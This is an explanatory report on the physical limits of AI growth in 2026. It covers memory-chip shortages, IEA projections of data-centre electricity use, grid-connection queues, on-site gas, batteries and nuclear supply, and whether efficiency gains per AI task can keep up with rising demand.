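Logic chips have since become harder to get. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues reported a shortage of wafers for N3, the TSMC manufacturing process behind many of the newest AI chips. Packaging seems to be easing, though extra packaging capacity helps little without memory to package. In June 2026, the market analysts TrendForce forecast that the gap between supply and demand for CoWoS would narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year, according to Cortex Advisory, a research firm.

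#### The memory shortage

HBM consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Memory companies have been converting factories that make ordinary DRAM to produce more HBM, which makes memory more expensive for everyone else. Samsung expects worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026).

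Each new generation of HBM also takes more manufacturing capacity. Jaejoong Kim, who runs Samsung's memory sales, said in October that the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, will have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring. A factory will therefore get fewer dies from each wafer, and Samsung doesn't expect its higher spending to overcome this limit. Samsung has already allocated all the HBM4 it will make in 2027.

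The other suppliers have also sold much of their future output. By the end of September 2026, Micron had committed over 75% of its planned production for fiscal 2027, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*. Some of its customer agreements run to 2031. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix has long-term contracts for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. CNews reports that SK Hynix has sold almost all of its output until 2029, but Ganglani's lower figure comes from the company's own earnings presentation.

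New memory factories will take years to increase supply. SK Hynix plans to spend at least $30 billion on capacity in 2026, up from about $23 billion in 2025. One new $13 billion plant won't open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end range from 2028 to after 2030. The IEA expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. Samsung says it will worsen in 2027 and continue in 2028, and Micron expects supply to be much tighter in both years than in 2026. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The company repeated the 2030 forecast in October.

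Memory companies benefit from saying this, because customers who fear a long shortage sign long contracts at high prices. The industry also has a history of building too much. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that investors were already worried about oversupply in July. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, which Ganglani attributes to fears that AI spending would slow. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Howell (2026) also identifies overcapacity as a risk.

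The contracts are better evidence than the forecasts, because customers have committed money. Micron's customers alone have pledged $32 billion. Given the contracts, a shortage through 2027 is very likely and one in 2028 is fairly likely. A shortage in 2030 depends on how much AI companies will want to spend by then, which memory companies don't know any better than anyone else.

In the meantime, chip production is still growing quickly. The total computing capacity of Google's AI chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

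Leading chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year, according to Epoch AI, so if computing capacity grows between 2.5-fold and 3.4-fold a year, power use grows between 1.8-fold and 2.4-fold. AI-focused data centres drew an average of 18 GW in 2025. At those rates they would draw roughly 60 to 105 GW in 2027. By comparison, the IEA expects all the world's data centres together to draw 114 GW in 2030.

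## How fast can electricity for data centres be added?

The world's data centres can draw about 120 GW, and the IEA expects developers to add another 120 GW by 2030. Large AI data centres in the United States tripled their capacity in 18 months, but a new grid connection can take five to ten years. Many developers plan to avoid the wait by building gas plants on their own sites, though these will probably supply less than a quarter of the new capacity.

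### What the IEA expects

Some of the projections are for energy, and others are for average power or capacity. The 2030 figure for AI-focused data centres comes from the IEA's April 2026 report, and most of the others come from its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November.

| Measure | Latest figure | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, all data centres | 485 TWh (2025) | 1,000 TWh (2030) |
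| Average power, all data centres | 55 GW (2025) | 114 GW (2030) |
| Capacity, all data centres | 120 GW (2026) | 240 GW (2030) |
| Electricity use, AI-focused data centres | 155 TWh (2025) | 465 TWh (2030) |
| Capacity, 93 large AI sites | 17 GW (September 2026) | About 50 GW when complete |

On average, data centres use only about half the power their capacity would allow. Operators fill their buildings with servers gradually, and the IEA notes that they often ask for a larger grid connection than they initially need. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* (2026) gives 17 GW as the capacity of all the world's data centres, but that figure covers only the 93 AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite.

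The IEA bases its projection on server shipments, because servers use most of a data centre's electricity. It starts with the computer industry's shipment forecasts for the next five years. The most important input is the number of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In the central projection, annual accelerator shipments grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. By 2030, manufacturers ship about 20 GW of AI servers a year, excluding the power needed to cool them.

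Satellite images provide a separate check on what developers are building. For its April report, the agency used them to estimate the capacity of 21 large AI sites in the United States from their finished floor space. This method measures potential capacity, because a finished building may still lack servers or electricity.

The agency also models three alternatives to its central projection, the Base Case. In the Headwinds Case, companies adopt AI more slowly and investment falls. In the High Efficiency Case, people use as much AI as in the Base Case, but each task takes less electricity. In the Lift-Off Case, demand is stronger and suppliers gradually clear the bottlenecks. In the first version of these projections, published in 2025, data-centre electricity use triples by 2030 in the Lift-Off Case and slightly more than doubles in the Base Case.

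By April 2026, the IEA had moved its Lift-Off Case closer to its Base Case for the next few years despite booming investment, citing physical constraints and local concerns. The cases diverge again after 2030, because suppliers will have had time to build more factories and power lines.

#### Why the projection could be too low

In the Base Case, AI-focused data centres grow by about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate, and draw an average of 53 GW by 2030. The chip growth rates in the previous section gave 60 to 105 GW as early as 2027.

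The upper end of that range is probably out of reach. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. AI data centres averaged 18 GW in 2025, so adding 25 GW a year for two years would bring the total to 68 GW before cooling, if all the new servers ran at full power. If they ran at half power, the total would be 43 GW in 2027, most of the way to the IEA's projection for 2030. If memory makers produce as much as those analysts think they can, that projection looks more likely to be too low than too high.

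How much electricity the new data centres use depends a lot on how hard they run. The International Energy Agency expects developers to add 120 GW, three-quarters of it for AI. That 90 GW could use about 790 TWh a year if it ran constantly. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* (2026), the agency expects AI data centres to use only about 350 TWh more than they do now. Some of the new sites will open too late in 2030 to use much electricity that year. But if all the new AI data centres ran at 80% of capacity for a full year, they would use about 630 TWh, and the total for all data centres would be closer to 1,300 TWh than 1,000.

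### From an application to a working supply

A data centre developer that wants grid power applies to the local utility or grid operator, whose engineers study whether the grid can carry the extra load safely and what upgrades it would need. New power plants go through similar studies, so a rush of data centre applications strains the same system that has to approve the plants to supply them.

If existing power lines can't carry the load, the utility has to build new ones, which means choosing a route, getting permits and negotiating with landowners. The site also needs transformers to lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the data centre can use. Transformer makers are short of skilled workers and of the special steel used in transformer cores. If the region lacks power plants, the project needs turbines too, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025.

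| Step | Wait, according to the IEA |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| New chip factory, for comparison | About 2 years |

These waits can overlap. A developer that orders transformers on the day it applies for a five-year connection will receive them years before it needs them, while one that waits for approval before ordering could add two or three years to the project. Large technology companies can afford to order early and risk having equipment they can't use. Smaller developers often can't, so they may face longer delays from the same queue.

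### Queues larger than the grid

By December 2024, large users had asked to connect 63 GW of demand to the main grid in Texas, about three-quarters of it for data centres. The queue had reached 130 GW four months later, and by January 2026 it was over 230 GW, nearly three times the grid's record demand.

Texas is an extreme case, but Asianet Newsable reports that planned data-centre capacity in Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland also far exceeds the peak demand that their grids can currently support. In Alberta, Canada, developers asked for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW.

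The size of the new sites is part of the explanation. The 21 American sites in the IEA's study range from 600 MW to 5 GW each. A country of about 6 million people, such as Denmark or Finland, would draw an average of about 4 GW at the typical European rate (Finns use more). Four or five of the larger AI campuses could therefore double a small country's electricity use.

Data centres also cluster, because developers want to be near customers, fibre-optic cables and skilled workers. Nearly all of the capacity planned in Northern Virginia is in or next to the existing cluster, which is the largest in the world. Developers choose Texas for its land and cheap power, and most of the capacity planned there would form new clusters near cities such as Dallas and Houston.

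Developers won't build all the data centres for which they have requested grid connections. By early 2026, data centres had requested 160 GW in Texas alone, more than the 120 GW that the IEA expects the whole world to add by 2030. At 25 GW a year, the world's memory makers would need more than six years to supply enough memory for that many servers. Even if every new data centre were built in Texas, a large part of the state's queue would have to be delayed until after 2030 or cancelled.

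Many of the requests are speculative or duplicates, because an application costs little compared with a data centre. Grid operators are trying to discourage such requests by asking for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready. Some connect ready projects first, regardless of when they applied, and others give priority to projects that avoid crowded parts of the grid.

Removing speculative projects would shorten the queue, but it wouldn't add capacity for the projects that remain. The plants waiting to connect in Texas also don't match what data centres need. They include 225 GW of wind and solar, which can't produce power on demand, and only 57 GW of gas. Batteries, the largest single technology in the queue, can only deliver power that other plants have generated.

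### Gas plants on the site

A developer can avoid some of the wait by generating its own electricity, as xAI did in Memphis. That site is the largest data centre to have relied mainly on its own power plants, though its gas turbines were largely a temporary measure. According to the IEA, xAI scaled them down once it had a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of backup batteries. Some developers, though, are now planning gigawatt-scale on-site plants.

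A data centre that makes its own power needs more generating capacity than it uses. Suppose a site needs 1,000 MW and buys turbines of 250 MW each. Four would be enough if they never stopped, but the site needs six, or 1,500 MW, to keep running if one fails while another is being serviced. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30% to 70% more on-site capacity than the data centre demands. A site on the grid can draw on hundreds of other power plants when one fails.

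On-site generation makes the turbine shortage worse. A gigawatt of data centres with on-site power may need up to 1.7 GW of turbines, and developers have to compete for them with utilities that want to build plants for the grid. Because the wait for a new turbine is about five years, the IEA doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster for data centres in general. It is faster for a company that already has turbines on order or can rent them.

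Developers have announced a lot of gas capacity. In April, the IEA counted over 100 GW of on-site plants at some stage of planning or construction, all but about 13 GW in the United States. By August, American developers had plans for about 180 GW of gas plants to power data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* (2026). That is almost as much gas capacity as the European Union has. The IEA had found plans for only 11 GW in Canada and 4 GW in the rest of the world.

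The 180 GW may include plants that would supply data centres through the grid, so it doesn't show that plans for on-site power had doubled since April. Counts also depend on which projects are included. In June, an IEA presentation put planned on-site gas power in the United States at only 47 GW.

The capacity under construction is a better guide than any of these totals. In April, about 5.6 GW of on-site gas capacity was being built. The agency checked satellite images of 63 planned sites with a combined capacity of 50 GW and found that developers had cleared land or started building at only about a fifth of them.

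The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030. If that is the plants' total capacity, they could supply only about 9 to 21 GW of demand, because sites install more capacity than they need. Even the top of the IEA's range is a small fraction of what developers have announced. The IEA's estimate seems reasonable given how few sites have started construction and how long turbines take to arrive.

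### Batteries and flexible connections

Many data centres need batteries to smooth out swings in demand, even when they have enough power. The chips in a large AI cluster work in step, all computing at one moment and exchanging data the next. Their combined demand can change by tens of megawatts, or half of what the site is built to draw, in less than a second. These swings can damage equipment on the site and disturb the local grid's voltage.

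Operators can smooth the fastest changes in power demand with capacitors, which store small amounts of energy and release it within milliseconds. Batteries handle longer swings and can also keep a site running when the grid is short of power. The IEA estimates that data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Batteries have to be charged from another source, so they can move electricity from one hour to another but can't replace a missing power plant.

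That is still useful, because grids have spare capacity for most of the year. Utilities normally promise a firm connection, which lets a customer draw its full power at any time, so they have to plan for the few hours when demand from everyone else is highest. With a non-firm, or flexible, connection, the customer agrees to use less during those hours, and the utility can connect it before building new lines and power plants.

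This could be a very good trade for a data centre. Suppose a 1 GW site has to switch off completely for 50 hours a year, an illustrative figure. It would lose 50 GWh of use each year, about 0.6% of the total. If it instead waited one more year for a firm connection, it would lose 8,760 GWh, as much as in 175 years of such cuts. The site could lose even less by running on batteries or backup generators during the cuts.

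More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are waiting for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that grid operators could connect up to 1,600 GW of these in the near term if they allowed flexible connections and installed equipment that lets existing lines carry more power. Both figures include solar farms, wind farms and storage as well as large users, so data centres would account for only part of the 1,600 GW.

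How flexible a data centre can be with its power use depends on what it runs. A company can pause a training run for an afternoon and continue it later. It can't easily pause a service that people are using, though it may be able to send their requests to another region. That requires spare chips in the other region, which are hard to find in a shortage. Office workers' agents may also be busiest on hot afternoons, when air conditioning strains the grid.

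Flexible connections can't solve every local problem either. A grid may have plenty of unused capacity across a state while the substation next to a planned data centre has none, and the developer then has to wait for an upgrade or build elsewhere.

### Solar, nuclear and contracts for power

The world is adding renewable electricity much faster than data centres are adding demand. Renewable output will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year through 2030, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, while data-centre use will grow by about 100 TWh a year. Data centres will have to share that supply with factories, electric cars and air conditioners.

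Solar panels are harder to use as a site's only supply. If panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, a data centre that needs 1 GW around the clock needs 4 GW of panels, plus enough batteries to last through the night. To keep running through several cloudy days in a row, it would need more of both, or a backup plant.

A mix of wind, solar and batteries can supply most of a data centre's electricity at a reasonable price. The IEA finds that portfolios matching up to 80% of a data centre's use hour by hour cost about as much as those that match it only over a year. Covering nearly all hours costs more because it takes much more storage.

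Technology companies buy renewable power through power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts with the owners of wind and solar farms. Those signed by data-centre companies cover the equivalent of almost half the industry's electricity use. But a contracted farm may be in another region, and may produce most of its power when the data centre doesn't need it. The contracts help pay for new generation, but they don't give the buyer a grid connection or an earlier place in the queue for one.

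Nuclear plants produce power day and night, which suits data centres, but few new ones will be ready this decade. Small modular reactors are designed to be assembled largely from factory-made parts. By early 2026, developers had announced 45 GW of them for data centres, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, though some of the announcements are only statements of intent between companies. The IEA expects the first commercial small modular reactors to start operating around 2030.

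The agency expects nuclear generation for data centres to rise from about 75 TWh to nearly 120 TWh by 2030. The increase equals about 5 GW of constant output, a ninth of the capacity of the small reactors that developers have announced. Most of the increase will probably have to come from existing plants. Microsoft has agreed to buy 835 MW from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner plans to restart in 2027. The restart will add to the country's supply, but Amazon's contract for up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant, which was already running, mostly changes who gets the power.

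Fossil fuels will meet much of the demand for electricity from data centres. According to TRT Haber's account of the IEA's projections, by 2030 gas will provide about 60% of the electricity for American data centres, and coal about half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewables will provide about 70%.

### Building abroad

If one grid has no spare capacity, a company can build its data centre in another country. Companies are planning almost 10 GW of data centres in the Middle East and more than 6 GW in Southeast Asia. Planned data centres in the European Union total 2.3 times its current capacity. India has introduced new tax breaks for data centres. Singapore paused new projects in 2019 but has since invited applications for 200 MW.

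About 65% of the data centre capacity under construction worldwide is still in existing clusters, and about 80% of current capacity is in China, the United States and the European Union, according to Mint. Building data centres abroad can also recreate the problem there, as in Denmark and Finland.

War has made the Middle East a riskier alternative for new data centres. Attackers targeted data centres there during the 2026 conflict, and the largest sites under construction worldwide cost between $20 billion and $50 billion each. Most of the region's very large projects are at an early stage, so investors can still cancel them.

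#### China and the United States

China is adding electricity several times as fast as the United States. The IEA forecasts that world electricity consumption will grow by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027. According to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy*, China will account for almost half of the growth in the next few years. That comes to about 500 TWh a year for China.

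The IEA forecasts in *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* that American electricity consumption will grow by close to 2% a year to 2030. The United States uses roughly 4,200 TWh a year, so this growth would add about 85 TWh a year, a sixth of China's increase. Power plants have to generate the electricity people use, so these consumption forecasts also give a rough idea of how fast each country's supply will grow.

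The difference matters because data centres would take a much larger share of the added electricity in the United States than in China. The United States has about half of the world's data-centre capacity and planned additions. If it also gets half of the growth in data-centre electricity use, its data centres will use about 50 TWh more each year, or 60% of the country's total annual increase. In China, the growth of all the world's data centres would take only about a fifth of the annual increase.

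China could therefore power a much larger AI industry without much strain on its national supply, but it does not yet have more data centres than the United States. Senior Chinese officials, including the president, have warned against building too many, and developers have cancelled a large number of projects. A country also needs chips and customers to benefit from ample electricity.

Other countries may eventually speed up too. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the last ten, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Much of that will be solar, which on average produces only a fraction of its capacity. Grids also have to carry the power, and the IEA calculates that annual spending on them needs to rise by about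 50% from today's $400 billion to meet demand in 2030.

### Opposition and the cost of upgrades

Residents and governments can stop a data centre even when the grid has room for it. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion, according to a count cited by the IEA. Goldman Sachs' figures for 2026, described earlier, link most cancellations and major delays to local opposition.

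Building further from towns would avoid some of this, but few developers do. Of the 21 large American sites the agency studied, 19 are within 65 km of a city with at least 100,000 people. Many of these sites will use far more electricity than the nearby city, so residents have reason to worry about their bills.

Those bills depend partly on who pays for new lines and substations. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on upgrades for a data centre that has asked for 1 GW, and plans to recover the money through a charge on each unit of electricity. If the data centre uses only 400 MW, it will pay less than half of what the utility expected, and other customers may have to cover the rest. A tariff that makes the data centre pay for most of the capacity it reserved, even if it doesn't use it, would protect those customers and make speculative requests more expensive.

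A data centre can lower other customers' electricity bills if the grid already has spare capacity. The cost of existing lines and power plants is largely fixed, so a large new customer that uses power steadily reduces the share everyone else has to pay. The IEA therefore treats the effect on prices as something regulators can influence through connection rules and tariffs.

Governments are both encouraging and restricting data centres. At least 37 American states offered tax incentives for them in late 2025, though the IEA warns that local opposition could threaten this support. Texas, which has received more connection requests than almost anywhere else, paused approvals in August 2026. A pause of a few months would make little difference to projects that already face waits of years, but a long one would give developers another reason to build their own gas plants or choose a different state.

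In November 2026, 14 Democrats in Congress joined Republicans to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would speed up data centres and fossil-fuel projects by limiting environmental reviews. If it becomes law, developers could get permits sooner for data centres and the gas plants to power them, but they would still have to wait about five years for the turbines.

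## Will efficiency gains keep up with demand?

Efficiency gains did not keep up with demand in 2025. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity than in 2024. People gave AI far more work, and much of it was harder.

### The same task and harder tasks

Electricity use is the product of two numbers:

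electricity = number of tasks × energy per task

If the energy per task fell to a tenth in 2025 and electricity use still rose by half, the number of tasks must have grown 15-fold. Tasks here have a fixed size, so an agent's job that uses as much energy as 200 simple queries counts as 200 tasks. The estimate also assumes that training took the same share of electricity in both years. According to the IEA, major model providers reported that their active users tripled, so the average user would have got about five times as much work out of AI as the year before.

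The energy needed for any given task can fall quickly while the average task people run takes more energy. Suppose a service handles 1,000 simple queries at 0.3 Wh each, for a total of 300 Wh. A year later, every kind of task takes a tenth of the energy, so a simple query needs 0.03 Wh and an agent's task that would have needed 50 Wh needs 5 Wh. If the service still handles 1,000 requests but 100 of them are now agent tasks, the total is 527 Wh, and the average request takes 76% more energy than before.

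The hardest tasks now use enormous numbers of tokens. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 used an average of 211 million tokens per attempt. Based on the earlier estimates for agents, each attempt would use about 38 kilowatt-hours without caching, or 8 if 95% of the input came from a cache. Even 8 kilowatt-hours is about as much energy as 25,000 ordinary chatbot queries use.

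### Where the savings come from

Better chips are the steadiest source of energy savings. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year, while *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 30%. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), chips' computing per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 but has doubled only about every 2.7 years since. At 30–40% a year, chips alone would need seven to nine years to cut the energy of a task tenfold, so a tenfold fall in one year must come mostly from models and software.

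Lower-precision arithmetic is one of those changes. *Position* gives about 3.5 joules per token for a model with 65 billion parameters that uses 16-bit numbers, and about 1.2 joules with 4-bit numbers. Chung and colleagues measured much smaller savings with 8-bit numbers. Developers also can't repeat this step many times, because halving the length of a 4-bit number twice leaves a single bit, and a model may give worse answers well before then.

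Compressing the KV cache saves about as much. Combining compression with 4-bit numbers might cut energy per token tenfold, to 0.35 joules, but that is a projection that *Position* made by multiplying savings from separate studies. DeepSeek says its V4 model, designed for contexts of a million tokens, needs about 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor needed. Nobody outside the company had replicated these figures when *Position* reported them.

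Developers also train small models to match older large ones, often by training them on the large model's output, a technique called distillation. No study measures the rate of this improvement separately. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures it together with every other improvement in models and software. It tracks the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with open models, whose prices competition keeps close to the cost of running them. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds that this cost fell about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the paper's result for one science benchmark at 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

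| Source of savings | Size | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year | Separate from the rows below |
| Models and software together | About 3-fold a year | Includes smaller models and the two rows below |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | Up to about 3-fold, once | Part of the threefold annual gain |
| Compressed KV cache | About 3-fold, once | Part of the threefold annual gain |

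Multiplying the first two rows implies that the energy needed for a fixed task falls about fourfold a year, well short of the IEA's tenfold. The savings could be smaller still. Gundlach and colleagues compare their threefold annual rate with a measured 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on unchanged hardware between 2023 and 2025. If the 3.1-fold gain took the whole two years, efficiency rose only about 1.8-fold a year.

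The choice of task explains part of the difference. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by score, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A tenfold fall is plausible for tasks that models have only recently learned to do, but too fast for tasks they could already do cheaply. If costs fell fourfold instead of tenfold, the work done in 2025 would have grown sixfold instead of 15-fold.

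Oviedo and colleagues estimate that improvements to models, serving software and hardware could together cut the energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20, while any one of these alone would cut it by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. These are total savings rather than annual rates, and they are measured from a large model running on H100 chips, which newer chips have already surpassed. If efficiency improved fourfold each year, the industry would reach even the 20-fold saving in little more than two years.

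Harder queries could cancel savings of that size. In the Microsoft study's example, a billion daily queries use 0.8 GWh a day, and making 10% of them long raises that to 1.8 GWh. Targeted savings then halve the total to 0.9 GWh, far short of the potential 8- to 20-fold reduction. The example implies that each long query uses about 11 Wh. If all billion queries were long, they would use about 11 GWh a day, more than 13 times the original amount.

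Long-range forecasts depend heavily on how long these efficiency gains last. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If the energy needed for a fixed task kept falling fourfold a year, they would do about 3,000 times as much work in 2030 as in 2025. In a June 2026 presentation, the IEA infers that its projection relies on rapid growth in new uses such as agents. Electricity use could also triple with a much smaller increase in work if efficiency gains slowed.

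### Cost per token and cost per task

Prices are easier to observe than energy use, so much of the evidence on efficiency comes from prices. Price per token can be misleading, because newer models often use far more tokens to solve the same problem. A model can also use fewer tokens and still cost more. In *OWE-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra cost $235 per attempt and Claude Fable 5.2 cost $105, although Astra used less than half as many tokens.

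Epoch AI found that the price per token of models reaching a fixed benchmark score fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For models that matched GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues instead multiplied each model's prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. The cost of reaching a given score fell only five- to tenfold a year. This rate is lower partly because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models write. They also left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and included many more models.

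The cost of running the newest and most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period. On one science benchmark, about half of the improvement in scores coincided with higher spending per run. The savings may therefore not lower the bill for someone who always uses the best model.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline by looking at the whole market instead of the cheapest model for each score. It combined 21,024 list prices with a measure of capability estimated from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given level of capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Prices of models already on sale barely moved. Nearly all of the decline came when developers released better models at similar prices, and half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. From January to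 July 2026, the price for a given level of capability did not fall overall.

Zhu could not tell whether the price per completed task had risen or fallen. His data on how many tokens each model needs came from a single set of measurements in summer 2026, which he had to apply to earlier months as well. He reported a decline in the first version of the paper but withdrew that finding in the November revision. His series also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given performance falls about 13-fold a year, so his result doesn't contradict that estimate.

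| Study | What it measures | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | Falls 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the most capable models | Rises 3- to 18-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at equal capability, whole market | Falls 1.7-fold |
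| Zhu | Price per completed task | Unclear |

Much faster falls in cost are easy to find over short periods. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the tasks on Aider, a coding benchmark, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) reports that the lowest cost of completing one step of a robot's task fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days. Both examples follow the cheapest model soon after the task became possible, when costs tend to fall fastest.

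The cost per task at a fixed score is the most useful of these measures for estimating electricity use, because it includes all the tokens a model needs. But competition can lower prices without saving any electricity, so the threefold rate for open models is a better guide than the five- to tenfold rate for all models.

### When cheaper tasks raise electricity use

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that James Watt's efficient steam engine had increased England's use of coal, because it made coal worth burning in industries that had never used it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox: the extra use outweighs the saving from efficiency.

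Whether efficiency gains reduce total electricity use depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the energy and price per task both fall tenfold, and the elasticity is a constant ε, the number of tasks grows by a factor of 10^ε. Each task takes a tenth of the energy, so total electricity use changes by a factor of 10^(ε − 1).

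| Price elasticity | Growth in tasks | Electricity use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 0.32 of the original |
| 1.0 | 10-fold | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16-fold | 1.6 times the original |

Electricity use therefore rises only if the elasticity is above one. Litowitz and colleagues argue that AI meets this condition because every tenfold fall in cost expands the market by more than tenfold. They cite the surge in use after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025.

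The figures for 2025 fit that argument but don't prove it. If prices had fallen tenfold and that had caused all of the 15-fold growth in work, the elasticity would have been about 1.2. But models also improved that year and many people tried AI for the first time, so some of the growth would have happened even if prices had stayed the same. In China, use tripled while the average price nearly doubled. Kim and colleagues assume an elasticity of only 0.2 to 0.7, based on studies of internet and other digital services. Neither figure comes from a measurement of how AI customers respond to prices, so the size of the rebound remains largely a guess.

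The calculation also assumes that the price falls as fast as the energy per task, but electricity is only about 7% of the price in the Effective Altruism Forum's model. If a better cooling system cut electricity use by 10%, the price of a task would fall by about 0.7%. Use would have to rise by more than 10% to cancel the saving, which would take an elasticity of about 14. An improvement that saves only electricity should therefore cause almost no rebound.

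Most of the improvements described above save chip time as well as energy. If new software lets a chip complete twice as many tasks a second, each task uses half as much electricity and bears half as much of the cost of the chip and its building. The cost of a task then falls almost in proportion to its energy use, so an elasticity of demand a little above one is enough for total electricity use to rise.

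During a chip shortage, price hardly matters. If customers are waiting for capacity, an operator that frees half of its chips through better software will rent them to someone else, so the data centre will produce more tokens but draw about as much power as before.

### An energy model of the United States to 2050

Kim and colleagues added AI to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates how economies produce and use energy over decades. Their AI sector sells computing, measured in arithmetic operations, and buys electricity to produce it. They use the same identity as above:

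electricity = operations × energy per operation

GCAM calculates the number of operations from income and prices. Kim and colleagues set the energy per operation, which covers cooling and networking as well as chips, and compare three paths for it in the United States. In the baseline, it does not improve from its starting level. In the Slow case, computing per joule rises by about 180% a decade, or 11% a year. In the Rapid case, computing per joule grows by 34% a year until 2035, doubling every 2.34 years.

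In the baseline, AI data centres use about 420 TWh a year in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, or roughly 10% of American electricity. The Slow case lowers these figures by a limited amount, while the Rapid case lowers them so far that Kim and colleagues consider the result implausible and treat it only as a test of extremes.

They then varied the price elasticity of demand from 0.2 to 1.2, which changed electricity use by no more than 5%, probably because the price of computing hardly changes in a baseline with fixed efficiency. The test therefore provides little evidence about rebound from efficiency gains, which would lower that price substantially.

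Income matters far more in the model. The baseline has an income elasticity of 2.5, meaning a 1% rise in income increases demand for AI by 2.5%. At that rate, doubling incomes would multiply demand by almost six. With an elasticity of 3.5, it would multiply demand by 11, and mid-century electricity use would be about 150% higher than in the baseline.

Electricity use falls as long as energy per operation falls faster than the number of operations grows. In the Rapid case, income growth raises demand faster than efficiency improves only if the income elasticity is very high, and mostly after efficiency stops improving in 2035. In the Slow case, more moderate elasticities are enough. Fast efficiency gains that stop can therefore leave electricity use higher in the long run than slower gains that continue.

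The study is more useful for this comparison than for its forecasts. In the Rapid case, efficiency improves 34% a year, which is no faster than chips are improving now and leaves out the larger gains from software. The case gives implausibly low results because demand in the model grows so slowly. The baseline holds efficiency fixed, and its electricity use doubles between 2030 and 2050, so the number of operations also only doubles. The world's token use has recently been growing about tenfold a year. That can't continue for decades, but a few more years of it would leave demand far above anything in the baseline.

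### How close chips are to physical limits

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, a physical limit that Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Litowitz and colleagues treat a token as carrying about 12 bits, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10^-20 joules per token. They estimate that actual use is 1.8 joules per token, about 5 × 10^19 times as much.

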